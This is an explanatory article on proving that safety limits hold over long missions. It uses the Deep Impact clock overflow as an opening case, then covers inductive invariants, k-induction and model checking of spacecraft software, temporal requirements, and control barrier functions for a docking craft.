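# Proving that a system's safety limits will hold for years

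## What it means for a safety limit to hold for a whole mission

Formal verification uses mathematical proof to show that a system, as a precise model describes it, always meets a stated requirement. Computer scientists first developed it for programs, and engineers later extended it to machines that move, such as aircraft, road vehicles and spacecraft. It is especially appealing for systems that are hard to reach. A deep-space probe or an implanted medical device may have to stay within fixed limits for years with little or no human help, and a fault that first appears in the ninth year can destroy it as surely as one that appears on the first day. It therefore matters a great deal how long a period of operation the proof covers. NASA's Deep Impact mission is a good first example.

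### The loss of Deep Impact

NASA launched Deep Impact in January 2005 to study the comet Tempel 1. That July, the spacecraft released a copper projectile into the comet's path and photographed the result. Sky & Telescope's *Deep Impact Meets Its End* (2013) gives August 2005 as the original mission's planned end, but the spacecraft still worked, so NASA kept using it. It flew past a second comet, Hartley 2, in November 2010 and then served as a remote observatory. *NASA declares end to Deep Impact comet mission* (Clark, 2013) reports that rocket burns in 2011 and 2012 put it on course to reach an asteroid in January 2020.

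Controllers last heard from the spacecraft on 8 August 2013. Because they spoke to it only about once a week, Michael A'Hearn, the mission's chief scientist, could only date the loss to between 11 and 14 August (*Mission Status Reports*, 2013). Controllers suspected that a software anomaly had left the on-board computers rebooting over and over, according to *Team Attempts to Restore Communications* (2013) from the Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL), which managed the mission for NASA. A computer in that condition does not fire the thrusters that hold the spacecraft's orientation, so the antennas would point in an unknown direction and the solar cells might face away from the Sun. NASA declared the mission over in September 2013, after more than a month without contact.

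JPL's *NASA's Deep Space Comet Hunter Mission Comes to an End* (2013) calls the exact cause unknown but mentions a potential problem with computer time tagging that could have led to the loss of orientation control. A'Hearn was more definite. He had already written that the team "determined the cause" on 30 August, and he told Clark that running the mission many years past its design lifetime had caused an overflow in the on-board time. He also told Vergano, in *NASA Declares End to Deep Impact Comet Mission* (2013), that the fault-protection software would have misread any date after 11 August 2013.

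A counter of fixed size overflows when it passes the largest value it can hold, and it usually then returns to zero, like the odometer of an old car. A 32-bit counter can hold 2^32, or 4,294,967,296, different values. People outside the mission soon noticed that this number fits the date. Wallace (2013), in *Deep Impact*, told a mailing list about time zones of a Reddit user's guess that some part of the software counted tenths of a second from midnight on 1 January 2000. A 32-bit counter doing this would last 13.61 years and run out on 11 August 2013.

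The match to the day is hard to attribute to chance, but the explanation is a reconstruction rather than a finding, and the mission's archive supports the start date but not the count of tenths of a second. *Deep Impact Spacecraft Clock Correlation* (Carcich, 2006) records that engineers set the spacecraft clocks to count from noon on 1 January 2000. This is close enough to the guess, since a noon start moves the overflow only twelve hours later, on the same day. But those clocks counted whole seconds. *Deep Impact/EPOXI Spacecraft Clock* (Carcich, 2011) describes the hardware as a microsecond counter feeding a 32-bit counter of seconds, which would take about 136 years to overflow. If a count of tenths existed, it was somewhere else on board.

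### States, trajectories and horizons

The *state* of a system is the values of everything that determines what the system can do next. For a spacecraft, that includes position, velocity, orientation, battery charge, the contents of the computer's memory and the clock. Someone who left out the clock would describe Deep Impact as being in much the same state on 10 and 12 August 2013, and could not explain why it worked on the first day but, if A'Hearn is right, not on the second.

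A *transition* is a single step from one state to the next, such as one program instruction or one clock tick. A *trajectory* is the sequence of states that a system passes through in one run. For physical motion, these states form a curve. In *Properties of Concurrent Programs*, Løvengreen writes a program's run as a chain of states s0, s1, s2, ..., with an action joining each state to the next. Most systems have many possible trajectories because starting conditions, commands and disturbances vary.

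Whether a limit always holds can depend on what counts as one transition. Suppose a program keeps two copies of a setting, x and y, which start out equal, and updates them by computing y = x + 1 and then x = y. If the whole update is one transition, the copies are always equal, but if each assignment is a separate transition, the program passes through a state in which they differ, and any other process that reads both copies at that moment gets inconsistent values. A proof that x always equals y is therefore correct only when the update is treated as a single transition.

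A *safety limit* is a condition on states or actions that the system must never violate. Some limits are physical. For example, a small satellite inspecting a space station might have to stay at least 200 metres away from it. Others restrict what the system does, such as a rule that a probe must not transmit while its battery is below 30 per cent charge. If the probe's computer stops working, the probe sends nothing and so still obeys its rule, but a satellite whose computer stops working keeps moving and may drift within 200 metres of the station. The distance limit is defined only by position, but whether the satellite can still obey it a minute from now also depends on its velocity, so a useful model has to include both.

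An *invariant* is a condition that is true in every state the system can reach. A safety limit therefore holds for good exactly when it is an invariant. (A limit on actions fits the same scheme if the state records which action is under way.) The *horizon* of a guarantee is the length of time or number of steps that it covers, and it is bounded if that length is finite and unbounded if it is not. This gives two claims that sound alike:

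- No violation within N steps: on every trajectory s0, s1, s2, …, the state sk satisfies the limit for every k from 0 to N.
- No violation ever: on every trajectory, sk satisfies the limit for every k, however large.

The unbounded claim implies the bounded one for any N, but not the reverse. Deep Impact illustrates how large the gap can be, assuming for the sake of the example that its clock counted tenths of a second. The limit here is that the clock must never jump backwards, and each tick is one step. From launch to the end of August 2005, the counter advanced by about 200 million ticks, which left it a little over two fifths full. A check of every possible trajectory of the planned mission would have correctly found no violation, because the violation came about 2.7 billion ticks after launch.

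In principle, checking a digital system over enough steps can prove that it will never violate a safety limit. If a system has M possible states and can reach a violation, it can reach one in fewer than M steps, because the shortest route never visits the same state twice. A check of M − 1 steps that finds no violation therefore proves that none can ever occur. But M doubles with each bit of memory. One 32-bit counter has about 4.3 billion states, and two together have about 18 billion billion. Proofs by induction avoid checking that many steps by showing that a suitable condition survives any single step, whenever in the mission that step occurs.

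A mission doesn't always need an unbounded guarantee. Deep Impact's clock of whole seconds will also overflow, in 2136, so a proof that it never overflows would fail because of a date that no one on the mission had reason to care about. A'Hearn reported that by January 2013 the spacecraft no longer had the fuel to reach another comet. A guarantee of thirty years would have been ample. But a bounded guarantee is only useful if the people who extend a mission know when it ends. Going by the count of tenths, the burns of 2011 and 2012 sent the spacecraft towards an encounter more than six years after the date on which its software would fail, and no one could have seen this from its good performance up to then.

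### Safety and liveness

The computer scientist Leslie Lamport gave the name *safety* properties to requirements of this kind, that something bad never happens. He distinguished them from *liveness* properties, which require that something good eventually happens, in *Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs* (1977). He was extending Robert Floyd's 1967 work on programs that run once and finish. Floyd proved that a program can finish only with a correct answer, and separately that it does finish. Lamport later explained that he needed broader notions because few programs made of several interacting processes are supposed to finish. Spacecraft control software isn't supposed to finish either. Lamport's method rests on the idea of invariance, which he credits to a 1975 paper by Ed Ashcroft in a note hosted by Microsoft.

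Owicki and Lamport's *Proving Liveness Properties of Concurrent Programs* describes a liveness property as an assertion that the program eventually reaches some desirable state. For example, a spacecraft's designers might require that the computer eventually resumes control of the thrusters after any reboot. An endless cycle of reboots violates that requirement, although no single reboot does.

A safety property is violated at a definite step, and nothing that happens later can undo the violation. A liveness property, such as the claim that a spacecraft will eventually answer, cannot be refuted by any finite record, because however long the spacecraft has been silent, it might still answer tomorrow.

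Adding a deadline turns a requirement that something eventually happens into a safety property. "The computer resumes control within ten minutes of a reboot" is a safety property because the state can include a timer, and the bad event is the timer passing ten minutes before the computer has resumed control. For a machine running on a battery, the version with a deadline is usually more useful, because the computer must recover before the battery runs out.

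Safety limits alone do not make a good specification, since a machine that does nothing satisfies many of them. For example, the Deep Impact spacecraft, which lost contact with Earth in 2013, has presumably not transmitted on a low battery since then. Still, the limits that a long mission must never break are safety properties, and proving them takes different mathematics from proving liveness. One proves a safety property by finding an invariant, whereas a liveness proof usually requires a quantity that shrinks with each step and cannot shrink forever.

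### Proof, testing and the model

A formal proof is a finite sequence of statements, each either a stated assumption or a consequence of earlier statements by explicit rules of logic. Because the rules are explicit, a computer can check every step. Lamport presented his method in 1977 as a way to get machine-verifiable proofs.

In testing, engineers run the system, or a simulator of it, on inputs they choose and look at what happens. By Løvengreen's definition, a property holds for a program only if it holds for every possible execution. One bad run therefore disproves the property, but testing can prove it only by covering every possibility. A rig that tried a billion combinations a second would need about 585 years to try every pair of values for the two 32-bit counters mentioned above.

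A'Hearn explained in June 2010 that before Deep Impact's encounter with Hartley 2, the team had to run the pre-programmed observations on simulators at JPL and at Ball Aerospace, the company that built the spacecraft, because a flyby offers no second attempt. But a rehearsal of events in November 2010 naturally uses clock readings from November 2010. To expose a fault in August 2013, the team would have had to set the simulator's clock forward. That test would probably be quick and easy, so the main weakness of relying on rehearsals is that someone has to think of the test.

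Other failures have the same pattern. In *Software Error Incident Categorizations in Aerospace*, Prokop (2023) studied 47 incidents, most of them in aerospace, in which software behaved unexpectedly (Deep Impact is not among them). In one, from 2007, a group of F-22 fighters lost navigation and communication when they crossed the 180th meridian, and the pilots had to follow their tankers back to Hawaii by sight. Prokop judged that extra code could have averted 17 of the 47 incidents, or 36 per cent, though she admits that her classification is subjective, and her abstract gives the share as 30 per cent. She asks how engineers could discover missing code if they test only against written requirements or only the code that exists. She also judged that a reboot would have cleared the problem in only 4 cases. That is not so surprising, because a restart does not change the date, and it helps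 only if it takes the system to a state from which the same failure does not follow.

A proof applies to a mathematical model of the system, which may not match the system itself. Suppose the claim is that after every tick the clock shows a later time than before. If the model represents time as an ordinary whole number t, the proof takes one line, because t + 1 is always greater than t. If the model represents a 32-bit register, then 4,294,967,295 + 1 gives 0 and the claim is false. Neither case contains a logical mistake, but only the second model describes the machine. Many modelling assumptions are similarly harmless at launch but wrong some years later. A proof also covers only the limits that somebody wrote down, so it can miss an unstated requirement, just as a test can.

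Engineers produce such proofs mainly with two kinds of software. Model checking software automatically searches the states that a model can reach, and either shows that none of them violates the limit or finds a trajectory that leads to a violation. In theorem proving, a person usually constructs a logical argument with a program that checks each step. The argument can cover infinitely many states at once because it is about formulas rather than individual states.

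## Proving by induction that software never leaves its limits

Mathematical induction proves a statement about every whole number by proving it for the first number and then showing that if it is true of one number, it is true of the next. For software, the numbers count steps. To prove that a condition is true in every state a program can reach, it is enough to prove two things:

- Every starting state satisfies the condition.
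- If a state satisfies the condition, so does every state that can follow it in one step.

A condition that meets both requirements is an *inductive invariant*. Shoham (2018), in *Undecidability of Inferring Linear Integer Invariants*, calls these requirements initiation and consecution, and adds a third, that the condition must imply the safety limit. The third requirement is needed because a condition such as "0 = 0" is inductive for every program but useless, since it rules out no states.

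Neither requirement depends on how many steps the system will take. Software that runs ten steps a second takes about 3.2 billion steps in ten years. If the condition failed at any of them, there would be a first failure, where one step led from a state that satisfied the condition to one that did not. The second requirement rules out such a step. The same argument, at the same length, covers a day or a century.

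In *bounded model checking*, by contrast, an engineer chooses a number of steps k, and software builds a formula describing every trajectory of that length. A solver then looks for a trajectory that contains a violation. The formula needs a new copy of the program's variables for every step. Checking the first 100 seconds of the mission takes a thousand copies, and checking all ten years would take 3.2 billion. Bounded model checking is therefore good at finding early violations, but it can't practically prove that a long mission has none.

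### A transmitter and a battery

Suppose a probe may have its transmitter on only when its battery holds at least 20 per cent charge. The program has three variables: the charge b, a switch called armed, and the transmitter. Both switches start off, and the battery may start at any charge. At each step, using the values from before the step, the following happens:

- b changes by any whole number from −2 to +5, within the range 0 to 100.
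- armed := (b ≥ 24), so it is on if the charge was at least 24 and off otherwise.
- transmitter := armed, so it takes the value that armed had.

The limit "transmitter on implies b ≥ 20" always holds, because the transmitter is on only if the charge was at least 24 two steps earlier, and two steps can remove at most 4 points.

But the limit is not inductive. A state in which armed is on, the transmitter is off and the charge b is 5 satisfies the limit, because the transmitter is off. One step later the transmitter is on and the charge is at most 10, which violates the limit. The probe can never be in the first state, since armed is on only if the charge was at least 24 one step earlier, and then it must still be at least 22. However, the second requirement applies to every state that satisfies the condition, even those the probe cannot reach, so the proof fails although the program is correct.

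The remedy is to add the missing fact. The stronger condition is "transmitter on implies b ≥ 20, and armed on implies b ≥ 22". It is true at the start because both switches are off. Now suppose that some state satisfies it. After the next step, armed is on only if the charge was at least 24, so the charge is now at least 22. The transmitter is on only if armed was on, in which case the charge was at least 22 and is now at least 20. Both parts survive the step, so the stronger condition is an inductive invariant and the limit holds for good. (This relies on a loss of at most 2 points a step, which may stop being true as the battery ages.)

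A stronger condition can be easier to prove than a weaker one, because the second requirement lets the prover assume that the condition holds before the step, and a stronger condition lets the prover assume more.

The 101 possible charges and two switches make 404 combinations. The probe can reach 268 of them, while 340 satisfy the stronger condition. One of the 72 unreachable states that also satisfy it has the transmitter on, armed off and the charge at 90. The probe can't reach this state because the charge would have had to be below 24 one step earlier. Including it does no harm, because no step leads from it to a violation. *On the decidability of the existence of polyhedral invariants in transition systems* (2017) points out that the reachable set of a safe program is always an inductive invariant, but usually a very complicated one. A good invariant is often a simple over-estimate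 of that set.

### Looking back more than one step

Another way to prove that the limit always holds is *k-induction*, which assumes the limit holds for k successive states instead of one. Ordinary induction is the case k = 1. The base case is a bounded check that the first k states satisfy the limit. The inductive step shows that if any k successive states satisfy the limit, every possible next state does too.

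With k = 2, the battery example needs no extra condition. The transmitter is off in the first state. It is also off in the second, because it takes the value armed had in the first, which was off. For any three successive states, we then assume the limit holds in the first two. If the transmitter is on in the third, armed was on in the second, so the charge in the first was at least 24. The charge has dropped by at most 4 points by the third state, so it is still at least 20.

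This argument never uses the assumption that the first two states satisfied the limit, although many proofs by k-induction do. It works because the second state must have a predecessor. The state with armed on and a charge of 5 has no possible predecessor, because the charge would have had to fall from at least 24 to 5 in one step.

*Model Checking C Programs with Loops via k-Induction and Invariants* (Rocha, Ismail and colleagues, 2015) uses a version of k-induction with a third check, the forward condition, which tests whether every loop in the program finishes within k rounds. If so, the bounded check has covered every possible run of the program. This can help with programs that stop, but not with a spacecraft's control software, whose main loop never finishes.

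Looking back further does not always work. Suppose the probe also has a test mode that is off at the start and that no instruction can turn on. In test mode, engineers could turn on the transmitter at any charge. The limit still holds because test mode is never on. But the inductive step must also consider states the probe can never reach. These include a run of a million states with test mode on and the transmitter off, followed by one in which the transmitter comes on at 5 per cent. Such a run can be any length, so no value of k rules it out. Requiring the k states to be all different guarantees that the proof succeeds for some k if the number of states is finite, but that k may be enormous. Adding "test mode is off" to the limit solves the problem immediately.

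*Software Verification with PDR* (2019) reports that safety limits in software often cannot be proved by k-induction for any k, and that the best tools therefore supply extra invariants. *Combining k-Induction with Continuously-Refined Invariants* (2015) gives the example of a loop counter that is only ever positive. The proof has to exclude negative values of the counter, because induction would otherwise cover them too, and the limit may be false there. Rocha and colleagues found that their method solved more problems with automatically generated invariants than without them.

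### Searching every state

Exhaustive model checking visits every state that a finite model can reach. It lists the starting states, adds every state that can follow them in one step, then every state that can follow those, and so on. If it runs out of new states without finding a violation, the limit holds for any number of steps, because the list then contains every reachable state and no step leads out of it.

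In the battery example, the search starts with 101 states, finds 79 more after one step and 88 more after two, and finds no new ones after three. It has then covered every mission, however long. Exhaustive model checking can therefore handle missions of any length, although the number of states is usually an obstacle.

Each added bit of memory doubles the number of states, and each added component multiplies it. Engineers call this growth *state explosion*. One remedy is symbolic model checking, which handles sets of states at once by storing a logical description of each set. For example, "armed on and b ≥ 22" describes 158 states of the battery model without listing them.

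How much this helps depends on the model. Pecheur's *Verification and Validation of Autonomy Software at NASA* describes tests on a small model of a robot's planning rules. A symbolic model checker took 0.05 seconds, while two that list states individually took about 30 seconds. The robot could move to many different states at any time, so logical descriptions of the states were much shorter than lists. Pecheur warns that for other systems the descriptions can also grow exponentially.

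In *Model Checking of Spacecraft Operational Designs*, Chrszon, Maurer and colleagues studied state explosion at the German Aerospace Center. They modeled how a satellite switches between modes and enlarged the model to see when different model checkers became too slow. They consider the results promising for early design work. The model also contains rules such as "the spacecraft must not be in its operating mode while the payload is off". They delete the states that break these rules, on the assumption that the finished satellite will prevent them. Deleting these states is reasonable when looking for deadlocks in a design, but it means the search cannot show that the finished satellite obeys the rules.

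The model also has to be small, which can hide problems. Pecheur notes that a property that holds for four components may fail for five, so some people regard model checking as a way to prove systems wrong rather than right. It is very good at finding errors. *Mars Code* (Holzmann, 2014) describes a published algorithm that lets several processes share a queue. Its inventors gave a four-page summary of a proof. When a master's student tried to reproduce the proof in a theorem prover, both the proof and the algorithm turned out to be wrong. Establishing this reportedly took several months. Lamport later showed that a model checker could expose the flaws in less than two days, most of which went into writing the model. Holzmann used a tool that extracts the model from the program automatically, and found the error in about 12 seconds.

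However, finding an error is easier than proving that there are none. Holzmann's check had one process put ten values into the queue and another take them out. This was enough to show that the algorithm was wrong, but if the check had found no error, it would have shown only that the algorithm works in that one arrangement. The student's theorem prover later proved the corrected algorithm, though this again took months.

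### Finding invariants automatically

In the battery example, a person can see that the charge must be at least 22 when armed is on. For a program with thousands of variables, it would be much better if software found such facts.

One approach is to fix the form of the invariant and leave a number open, as in "armed on implies b ≥ d". The search begins with d = 101, which allows no armed states. A solver then looks for a step from a state that the current guess allows to one that it excludes. It might find the step from a charge of 60 with armed off to a charge of 58 with armed on, in which case the search lowers d to 58 and runs the solver again. Eventually d reaches 22, and the solver finds no further step. *2LS for Program Analysis* (2023) describes a tool that works this way and combines the search with k-induction and bounded model checking. If the invariant it finds is too weak to prove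 the limit, the tool checks whether a violation is possible within k steps, and if not, it increases k and tries again.

The search can be very slow. For a loop that keeps adding one to an unconstrained 64-bit number, *2LS for Program Analysis* estimates that the simple version would not finish within a human lifetime, so the tool uses faster methods for some kinds of numerical bound. Many other tools use *widening*. When a bound keeps changing, they move it by a large jump or drop it. This ensures that the search ends, but it can lose a fact the proof needs. If d fell from 58 to 55 to 51 and the tool dropped the lower bound, it would be left with "armed on implies b ≥ 0", which is true but doesn't prove the limit. The tool would then warn of a violation that cannot happen. *Completeness in static analysis by abstract interpretation, a personal point of view* (2022) mentions such false alarms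 on industrial programs, and notes that advanced tools such as Astrée avoid many of them by combining several forms of invariant and several ways of searching.

No tool can succeed on every program. Shoham gives the example of a simple program that takes a positive whole number x, computes x² by adding x repeatedly, computes 2x² in the same way, and checks that the second result is twice the first. The check always passes, but no inductive invariant that uses only linear arithmetic, meaning sums and comparisons without products of variables, can prove this.

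When the program has computed x² and is about to compute 2x², the first result is 4 if x = 2 and 16 if x = 4. A linear formula describes a finite list of regions with flat sides, and any such region that contains two points also contains the point halfway between them. If one region contains both of these states, the formula also allows the state with x = 3 and a first result of 10, which is impossible because 3² is 9. From there the program adds 3 six times and gets 18, which is not twice 10. Putting the states for 2 and 4 in separate regions fixes the problem only for that pair. There are infinitely many even values of x and only finitely many regions, so some region must contain the states for two of them, and the formula then allows an impossible state halfway between those two.

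A formula with multiplication does prove the program correct, but Shoham also proves that no tool can always tell whether a linear invariant exists. She runs the squaring program alongside an arbitrary simple computer, so that a linear invariant exists exactly when that computer eventually stops. A tool that could always tell whether an invariant exists could therefore always tell whether a computer stops, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can do that.

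These results concern programs whose numbers can be arbitrarily large. A flight computer has finite memory, so an exhaustive search could in principle settle any question about it, but there are so many possible states that the search would take far too long. In practice, engineers choose a form of invariant that they expect to work and help the tool when it fails.

### Requirements with time limits

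So far the limit has been a condition on single states. Many requirements also relate one time to another, such as the requirement in the previous section that a spacecraft's computer resume control within ten minutes of a reboot. *Mission-time Linear Temporal Logic* (MLTL) is a notation for requirements like this in which every statement about time has a finite range of steps. Kosaian, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Formalizing MLTL Formula Progression in Isabelle/HOL*, define its four time operators, for whole numbers a and b with 0 ≤ a ≤ b:

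- G[a,b] p means that p is true at every step from a to b.
- F[a,b] p means that p is true at some step from a to b.
- p U[a,b] q means that q is true at some step from a to b, and that p is true at every step from a until then.
- p R[a,b] q means that q is true at every step from a to b, except that once p and q have been true together, q no longer has to be.

At ten steps a second, ten minutes is 6,000 steps and ten years is 3,155,760,000. The requirement therefore becomes

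G[0, 3155760000] (reboot → F[0, 6000] control)

In words, if the computer reboots at any step during the ten years, it is back in control within 6,000 steps. The battery limit is G[0, 3155760000] (transmitter → b ≥ 20).

Because every range is finite, a long enough record of a run always shows whether the run met the requirement. The formula also includes its horizon, so someone who extends the mission can see that the guarantee ends after ten years. A longer horizon need not make the proof longer, because an inductive invariant for the battery limit proves the formula for every horizon.

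If a record ends before step a, F[a,b] p counts as false but G[a,b] p counts as true, because nothing contradicts it. A log that stops early can therefore satisfy a G requirement that the spacecraft would have gone on to break. Kosaian and colleagues wrote the definitions of F and G in a theorem prover so that a computer could check arguments about them, and in doing so they found and corrected several errors in earlier handwritten proofs.

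### What engineers have checked on spacecraft

The best-documented case is the Remote Agent, software that NASA's Ames Research Center and JPL developed to let a spacecraft plan and carry out its own activities. It flew on the probe Deep Space 1 in May 1999. *Formal Analysis of the Remote Agent Before and After Flight*, by Havelund, Lowry and colleagues, describes how they applied SPIN to it twice. SPIN is a model checker for programs with several processes running at once, and it tries every order in which their steps could occur.

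They carried out the first analysis in April and May 1997, while the software was still in development. They studied the part that stops tasks from interfering with each other, for example when one task tries to turn on a camera and another tries to turn it off. They reduced about 3,000 lines of code to a 500-line model by hand, which took 12 person-weeks. SPIN then typically searched between 3,000 and 200,000 states at a time, and each search took no more than about 20 seconds.

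The analysis found five errors. One allowed a task to end without releasing a device it had reserved, and three could leave tasks running after a condition they depended on had failed. The fifth merely made some code run twice. According to Pecheur, the developers considered four of the five important and thought ordinary testing would have missed them.

One error involved a process that checks for inconsistencies and then sleeps until something changes. Before sleeping, it reads a counter to see whether anything has changed in the meantime. If a change arrives after it reads the counter but before it is asleep, it misses the signal and sleeps anyway. The team recommended making reading the counter and going to sleep a single uninterruptible action.

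The Remote Agent took control of Deep Space 1 on the morning of 17 May 1999. About 20 hours later, the part that carries out plans stopped responding. Two processes were each waiting for a signal that only the other could send, because one had missed a signal between looking at a counter and going to sleep. It was the same kind of error as in 1997, in a different part of the program. More than 300 hours of system-level testing had not revealed it, because it required very unlikely timing. A ten-year mission lasts almost 300 times as long as those tests, so even unlikely timing has many more chances to occur. The team diagnosed the fault the same day, and a six-hour run that Friday completed the remaining objectives. Managers chose not to send a correction to the spacecraft, because nobody had tested the correction enough and the fault was unlikely to recur.

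The SPIN specialists at Ames, who had not been told where the fault was, tried to find it over a weekend. One group read the code and picked out about 700 suspicious lines. A second group modelled them, and by Sunday the model checker had reproduced the deadlock. The result is impressive but not quite a test of model checking alone, because the specialists knew roughly which processes were involved and several recognised the pattern from 1997. They also simplified the program informally. For example, they kept the number of states small by making the counter return to zero after three changes, so three changes in a row would look like none. Such a simplification can create errors that the real program does not have or hide errors that it does, although the deadlock here was real.

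The 1997 analysis could not have caught the flight error because developers wrote the faulty code after the analysis ended. Havelund and colleagues add that in 1997 they aimed to evaluate the method and lacked the resources to check the whole program.

JPL also used SPIN on the Mars rover Curiosity, which landed in 2012 and runs 120 tasks in parallel. Holzmann reports that engineers checked the procedure that decides which of the two computers takes control at start-up, the file system, and the data-management software. They found several weaknesses and corrected them before launch. The data-management software had about 45,000 lines, and they wrote a model of about 1,600 lines to check it. They repeated the file-system check after every change to the code and often found new errors.

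This degree of checking is unusual. Chien (2022), in *Formal Methods for Trusted Space Autonomy*, reviewed the autonomous software that JPL and its partners had flown and found that engineers relied mainly on testing and human review. For example, NASA planned a six-month trial of software that let the Earth Observing One satellite analyse its own images and choose what to photograph next, but then used it for more than a dozen years. The software had over 100,000 lines. Engineers tested it at length and reviewed more than 80 ways it might harm the satellite, but the formal methods they used were mostly *static analysers*, programs that examine code for likely mistakes without running it. The same was true of the planning software for the Perseverance rover, about 56,000 lines long, which JPL intended to start using in 2023.

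Chien counts static analysers as formal methods, but the ones used on these missions do not generally prove that a safety limit holds. On Curiosity, engineers ran four analysers every night, and Holzmann was surprised by how little their warnings overlapped. The small overlap suggests that at least some of the analysers missed many of the mistakes.

Testing leaves errors behind as well. Chien cites a rate of 0.1 remaining defects per thousand lines for the Space Shuttle's flight software, which was exceptionally well checked. At that rate, 56,000 lines would contain five or six defects. He thinks formal methods are essential for future missions, but says they remain rare for several reasons. Specifications are difficult to write, the methods don't handle the mixture of geometry, time and resources in space operations well, searches quickly become too large, and few people have the necessary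 skill. World-class experts carried out the SPIN analysis for Curiosity.

More recent work has concentrated on stating requirements precisely and watching for violations. Kosaian and colleagues report that NASA has used MLTL for fault diagnosis in the knee of Robonaut2, a robot on the International Space Station. They also report that engineers on Gateway, a station NASA planned to put in orbit around the Moon, chose MLTL to write their requirements and were running R2U2, a run-time monitor that checks MLTL formulas. Such a monitor can be very useful on a long mission, but it detects violations when they happen, whereas an inductive invariant proves in advance that they cannot happen.

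## Proving that physical motion stays inside a safe region

Software changes state in steps, but a spacecraft approaching a docking port moves continuously, so it has no "next state" and induction needs a different form. Engineers describe such motion with *differential equations*, which give each quantity's rate of change in any state. A prime marks a rate of change, so if d is a distance in metres, d' is in metres per second.

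Consider a craft flying straight towards a port. Let d be the distance left, v the closing speed, and b the braking that its thrusters are providing, which can be anything from 0 to a maximum B. Then

d' = −v and v' = −b.

The safety limit is d ≥ 0. A craft that reaches the port with any speed left would have to pass through it, so the limit requires the craft to stop in time. Like the limit in the battery example, it is too weak to prove by itself. A craft that is 1 metre away and closing at 2 m/s satisfies the limit, but a small thruster can't stop it before it hits the port.

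The stopping distance supplies a stronger condition. At full braking, the craft needs v/B seconds to stop and covers v²/(2B) metres. So let

h = d − v²/(2B),

which is the distance that would remain after an emergency stop. Wherever h ≥ 0, it is also true that d ≥ 0, so it is enough to prove that h never becomes negative.

### Nagumo's condition

A continuous trajectory can leave the safe region, where h ≥ 0, only by crossing its boundary, where h = 0. In a 1942 paper, the mathematician Mitio Nagumo worked out what must be true at the boundary to keep trajectories inside. Menner and Lavretsky (2024) translated that paper into English in *Translation of Nagumo's Foundational Work on Barrier Functions*. *Control Barrier Functions* (Ames, Coogan and colleagues, 2019) gives the modern form of the result, which is that no trajectory leaves the region if and only if h' ≥ 0 at every state with h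 = 0, meaning that the motion on the boundary does not point outward.

To find h', one applies the chain rule of calculus and substitutes the equations of motion:

h' = d' − (v/B)v' = −v + (v/B)b = −v(1 − b/B).

Under full braking (b = B), the distance left and the stopping distance shrink at the same rate, so h stays constant (h' = 0). A craft therefore never hits the port if it brakes fully whenever h reaches 0 and turns its thrusters off once it has stopped.

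This argument did not require solving the equations, which would mean finding a formula for the craft's position at every future time. Such a formula is easy to find for constant braking, but most nonlinear equations have none. Nagumo's condition involves only the rates of change in individual states, much as induction involves only single steps, so a proof that covers ten years is no longer than one that covers ten minutes.

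It has two technical requirements. The first is that the slope of h must not be zero on the boundary. Suppose the safe region is x ≥ 0 and a point moves left at 1 m/s. If the region is described by h = x³, then h' = −3x², which is 0 at x = 0, so the condition seems to hold even though the point leaves the region. Describing the same region by h = x gives h' = −1, which shows that the point is leaving.

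Second, each starting state must have only one trajectory. The equation x' = −√|x| breaks this rule because a point that starts at 0 can either stay there forever or follow x = −t²/4. Nagumo therefore distinguishes regions in which at least one trajectory stays from regions that no trajectory leaves. To ensure that a region of the first kind is also of the second, he limits how sharply the rates of change may differ between a point outside the region and the nearest point inside it.

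### Barrier certificates and control barrier functions

In the 2000s, researchers who wanted to verify machines that combine software with physical motion introduced the *barrier certificate*, and Ames and colleagues think they rediscovered Nagumo's theorem in doing so. A barrier certificate is a function W of the state that meets three conditions:

- W ≤ 0 in every starting state.
- W > 0 in every unsafe state.
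- W' ≤ 0, so W never increases along a trajectory.

W starts at or below 0 and cannot rise, so the system never reaches an unsafe state. For a docking craft that always brakes fully, W = −h is a barrier certificate.

However, the third condition applies everywhere, not just on the boundary, so h can never decrease. The craft would have to brake fully from the first moment, even kilometres away, and would stop far short of the port.

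A *control barrier function* avoids this by letting h fall, but more and more slowly as it approaches 0. The condition is

h' ≥ −α(h),

where α is any continuous, strictly increasing function with α(0) = 0. The function h is a control barrier function if some available action satisfies this inequality in every state. A common choice is α(h) = γh, where γ is a positive constant. Then h can fall no faster than h(0)e^(−γt), which never reaches 0.

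In the docking example, this choice gives b ≥ B(1 − γh/v). With B = 0.02 m/s², γ = 0.01 per second and a closing speed of 1 m/s, the craft need not brake at 150 metres. It must brake at 0.005 m/s² or more at 100 metres, and at 0.015 m/s² or more at 50 metres. At 25 metres, h is 0 and the craft must brake at the full 0.02 m/s².

Ames and colleagues prove that this extra freedom involves no loss of generality. If any controller can keep the system inside a closed and bounded region with a suitable boundary, then h satisfies the condition for some α. They also note that if noise pushes the system slightly outside the region, h becomes negative and −α(h) positive, so h has to rise and the system returns. This works only if some action can raise h. The docking craft has no such action while it is closing, because even full braking only holds h constant.

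One safety limit can have several control barrier functions. The distance d is not one by itself, because its rate of change, d' = −v, does not depend directly on the braking b. Ames and colleagues handle such cases by building a second function from the first. Here it is γd − v, which stays positive only while the closing speed v is below γd. This rule is simpler than the stopping-distance rule but stricter. Following v = γd takes braking of γ²d, so with B = 0.02 the craft may approach at no more than 1.41 m/s at 100 metres, whereas the stopping-distance rule allows 2 m/s.

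Finding h is often the hardest part. The docking h came from imagining an emergency stop, and Ames and colleagues describe a general version of this method. The engineer picks an emergency manoeuvre, such as a hard turn, and defines h as the smallest safety margin the system would ever have if it began that manoeuvre now. This h is easy to compute if the manoeuvre has a simple formula, but otherwise the engineer again has to solve or simulate the equations. Software can also search for a polynomial h by trying to write the required inequalities as sums of squares, which can never be negative.

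A third method is to divide the states into a grid and calculate which of them are safe. Ames and colleagues describe a two-wheeled Segway that had to stay within 15 degrees of upright. Its model has three quantities, and a grid with 75 values of each has 421,875 points. A fourth quantity would bring the total to almost 32 million. The engineers then fitted a polynomial to the safe region, which made it practical to use but also means that the proof for the grid does not automatically apply to the fitted formula. (They used it to correct the controller's commands during operation, an idea that engineers also apply to neural networks.)

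### Worn thrusters and late decisions

With B = 0.02 m/s², a craft 100 metres away and closing at 2 m/s has a stopping distance of 2²/0.04 = 100 metres, so h is 0 and the craft stops just as it reaches the port. Suppose that years of use have worn the thrusters so that they provide only 0.015 m/s². The square of the speed then falls by 2 × 0.015 × 100 = 3, from 4 to 1, and the craft hits the port at 1 m/s. When the craft began to brake, the software would have calculated h = 0, but the true value was about −33 metres.

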